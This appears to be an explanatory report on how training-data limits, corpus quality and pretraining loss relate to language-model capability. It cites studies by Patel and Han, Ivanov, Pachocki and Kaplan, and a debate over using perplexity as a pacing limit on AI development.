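Developers who need text in a particular language reach the data limit sooner. Stan puts Chinese at 1.3% of global web content and English at 49%, a ratio of about 38. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance. Web shares are a poor measure of how much text exists in books or on private platforms. But where a developer cannot buy a corpus ten times larger, the gain from more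 compute depends on how much a tenth pass over the existing data helps.

### What better corpora have added since 2019

Training corpora improved every year, so their history might offer a more direct estimate. Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model with a newer design and optimizer. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger web collection that its makers filtered with a trained classifier. Patel and Han could not compare the models by loss, because each corpus would favour its own kind of text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

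At the largest budget, better corpora improved scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Over the six years, these gains averaged about 51% a year for corpora and 24% a year for recipes. The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of a corpus effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a newer corpus helped old and new recipes about equally.

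The 12.0 measures the difference in quality between the texts the models saw, not the value of more text, because the 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, was large enough for runs this short. With 10¹⁹ operations, a model with more than 185 million parameters cannot finish a single pass over its 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the budget suits a model of about 290 million parameters that processes 5.8 billion tokens, less than two-thirds of the corpus. A model of 100 million parameters would make 1.9 passes, but the measurements by Chai and Xiong suggest that a second pass is nearly as good as new text.

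Size may still have helped indirectly, because a developer with a larger web crawl can keep only the best few percent and have enough text left. The benchmark scores may also overstate the quality of the newer corpora, because their makers increasingly chose text for its effect on model performance, and similar benchmarks are a common way to measure that effect.

Researchers could use the same method to measure the effect of corpus size by drawing two random samples from one corpus, so that data quality would be the same in both runs. A model with 50 million parameters could make ten passes over a sample of 1 billion tokens in one run and one pass over a sample of 10 billion in the other. Each run would take 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a third of the largest budget in the study.

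Patel and Han warn against a simple reading of their ratio. They think better recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, through stable training and fitting models into memory, which small-scale tests cannot show. They also expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from low-quality text as well as high-quality text. Similarly, in filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues, larger models eventually did better with unfiltered text than with filtered text. If this holds at the frontier, 12.0 is too high an estimate of what better selection can add there, and the number of unique tokens matters more than it did in these runs.

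### Loss at the frontier

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, the loss of 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

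We can't tell from the acceleration how much a larger corpus lowers loss, because the chart plots loss against release date, and a developer can change the corpus, compute, model size and training method together between releases. The stock of human-written text did not suddenly grow in 2026, so it is unlikely to explain the acceleration. A developer may have started to use more of the existing text, or more text that resembles the test set. A critic raised the second possibility, pointing out that the test set is code and that recent models train on more code.

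Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on that objection. He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training cutoffs. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly changed his results. That makes the objection less serious for open models, but OpenAI may have shifted its training mixture further than the developers of those models did.

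### From loss to ability

A predicted gain of 0.06 nats matters to users only if it changes what the model can do. Qin and colleagues tested whether models that reach the same loss in different ways differ in ability. They compared single-pass runs with runs on repeated or paraphrased text, using two groups of tasks. The first group included school mathematics, trivia and programming problems. Models this small answer such problems almost at random, so the researchers measured how well each model predicted the correct answer, in bits per byte. They used ordinary accuracy for the second group, five tests that included reading comprehension and sentence completion.

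In both groups, the runs fell on a single curve. Models with the same held-out loss did about equally well, whether they had reached that loss with new text, old text or paraphrases. If that holds more widely, a developer who can forecast the loss after ten passes can also forecast ability, and can use the same curve to compare both options.

The evidence is limited to models with at most 600 million parameters. The score for the first group is itself a prediction loss, so part of the agreement follows from the choice of measure. The match also breaks down after heavy repetition, where benchmark scores can hold up long after the held-out loss has started to rise, as in the diffusion-model experiments. A forecast based on loss could lead a developer to stop training too early there.

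The relation is even weaker in finished products, because after pretraining on text, developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems, writing working code and following instructions. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

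Pachocki had proposed that developers adopt common limits on AI development, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Kaplan objects to using perplexity alone as the limit. He argues that this would miss the progress made by reinforcement learning, would be easy to evade and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries greater risks of misbehaviour.

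OpenAI's models show how poorly loss can predict capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article). The later reasoning model o3 scored 149 at roughly the same loss as GPT-4o (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

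Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress came in this way, without a lower loss. He fitted the capability scores of his 19 models to the perplexity of the base model and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the overall rate of improvement among the best open-weight models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, when developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, so the share may differ in other periods. It may also differ for closed models.

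A developer can also change a model's loss without changing its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a highly capable model could never write the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Milder versions of this artificial case arise whenever two developers filter different material from their corpora and then test on the same text. Larsen and colleagues also list the unknown floor of the loss among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. This difficulty affects corpus forecasts too, because estimates of the floor vary so widely with the formula that nobody can say what fraction of the remaining improvement a gain of 0.03 nats represents.

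In Pachocki's account, the techniques developers apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that the model gained by learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, a better base model should make reinforcement learning more productive, and a corpus that lowers the loss slightly could raise the final ability by more than the drop in loss suggests. Kaplan's comparisons do not rule this out, because the finished models had different amounts of later training. A direct test would train one base model on ten passes over a corpus and another on a single pass over ten times the text, give both the same reinforcement learning, and then compare what they can do.
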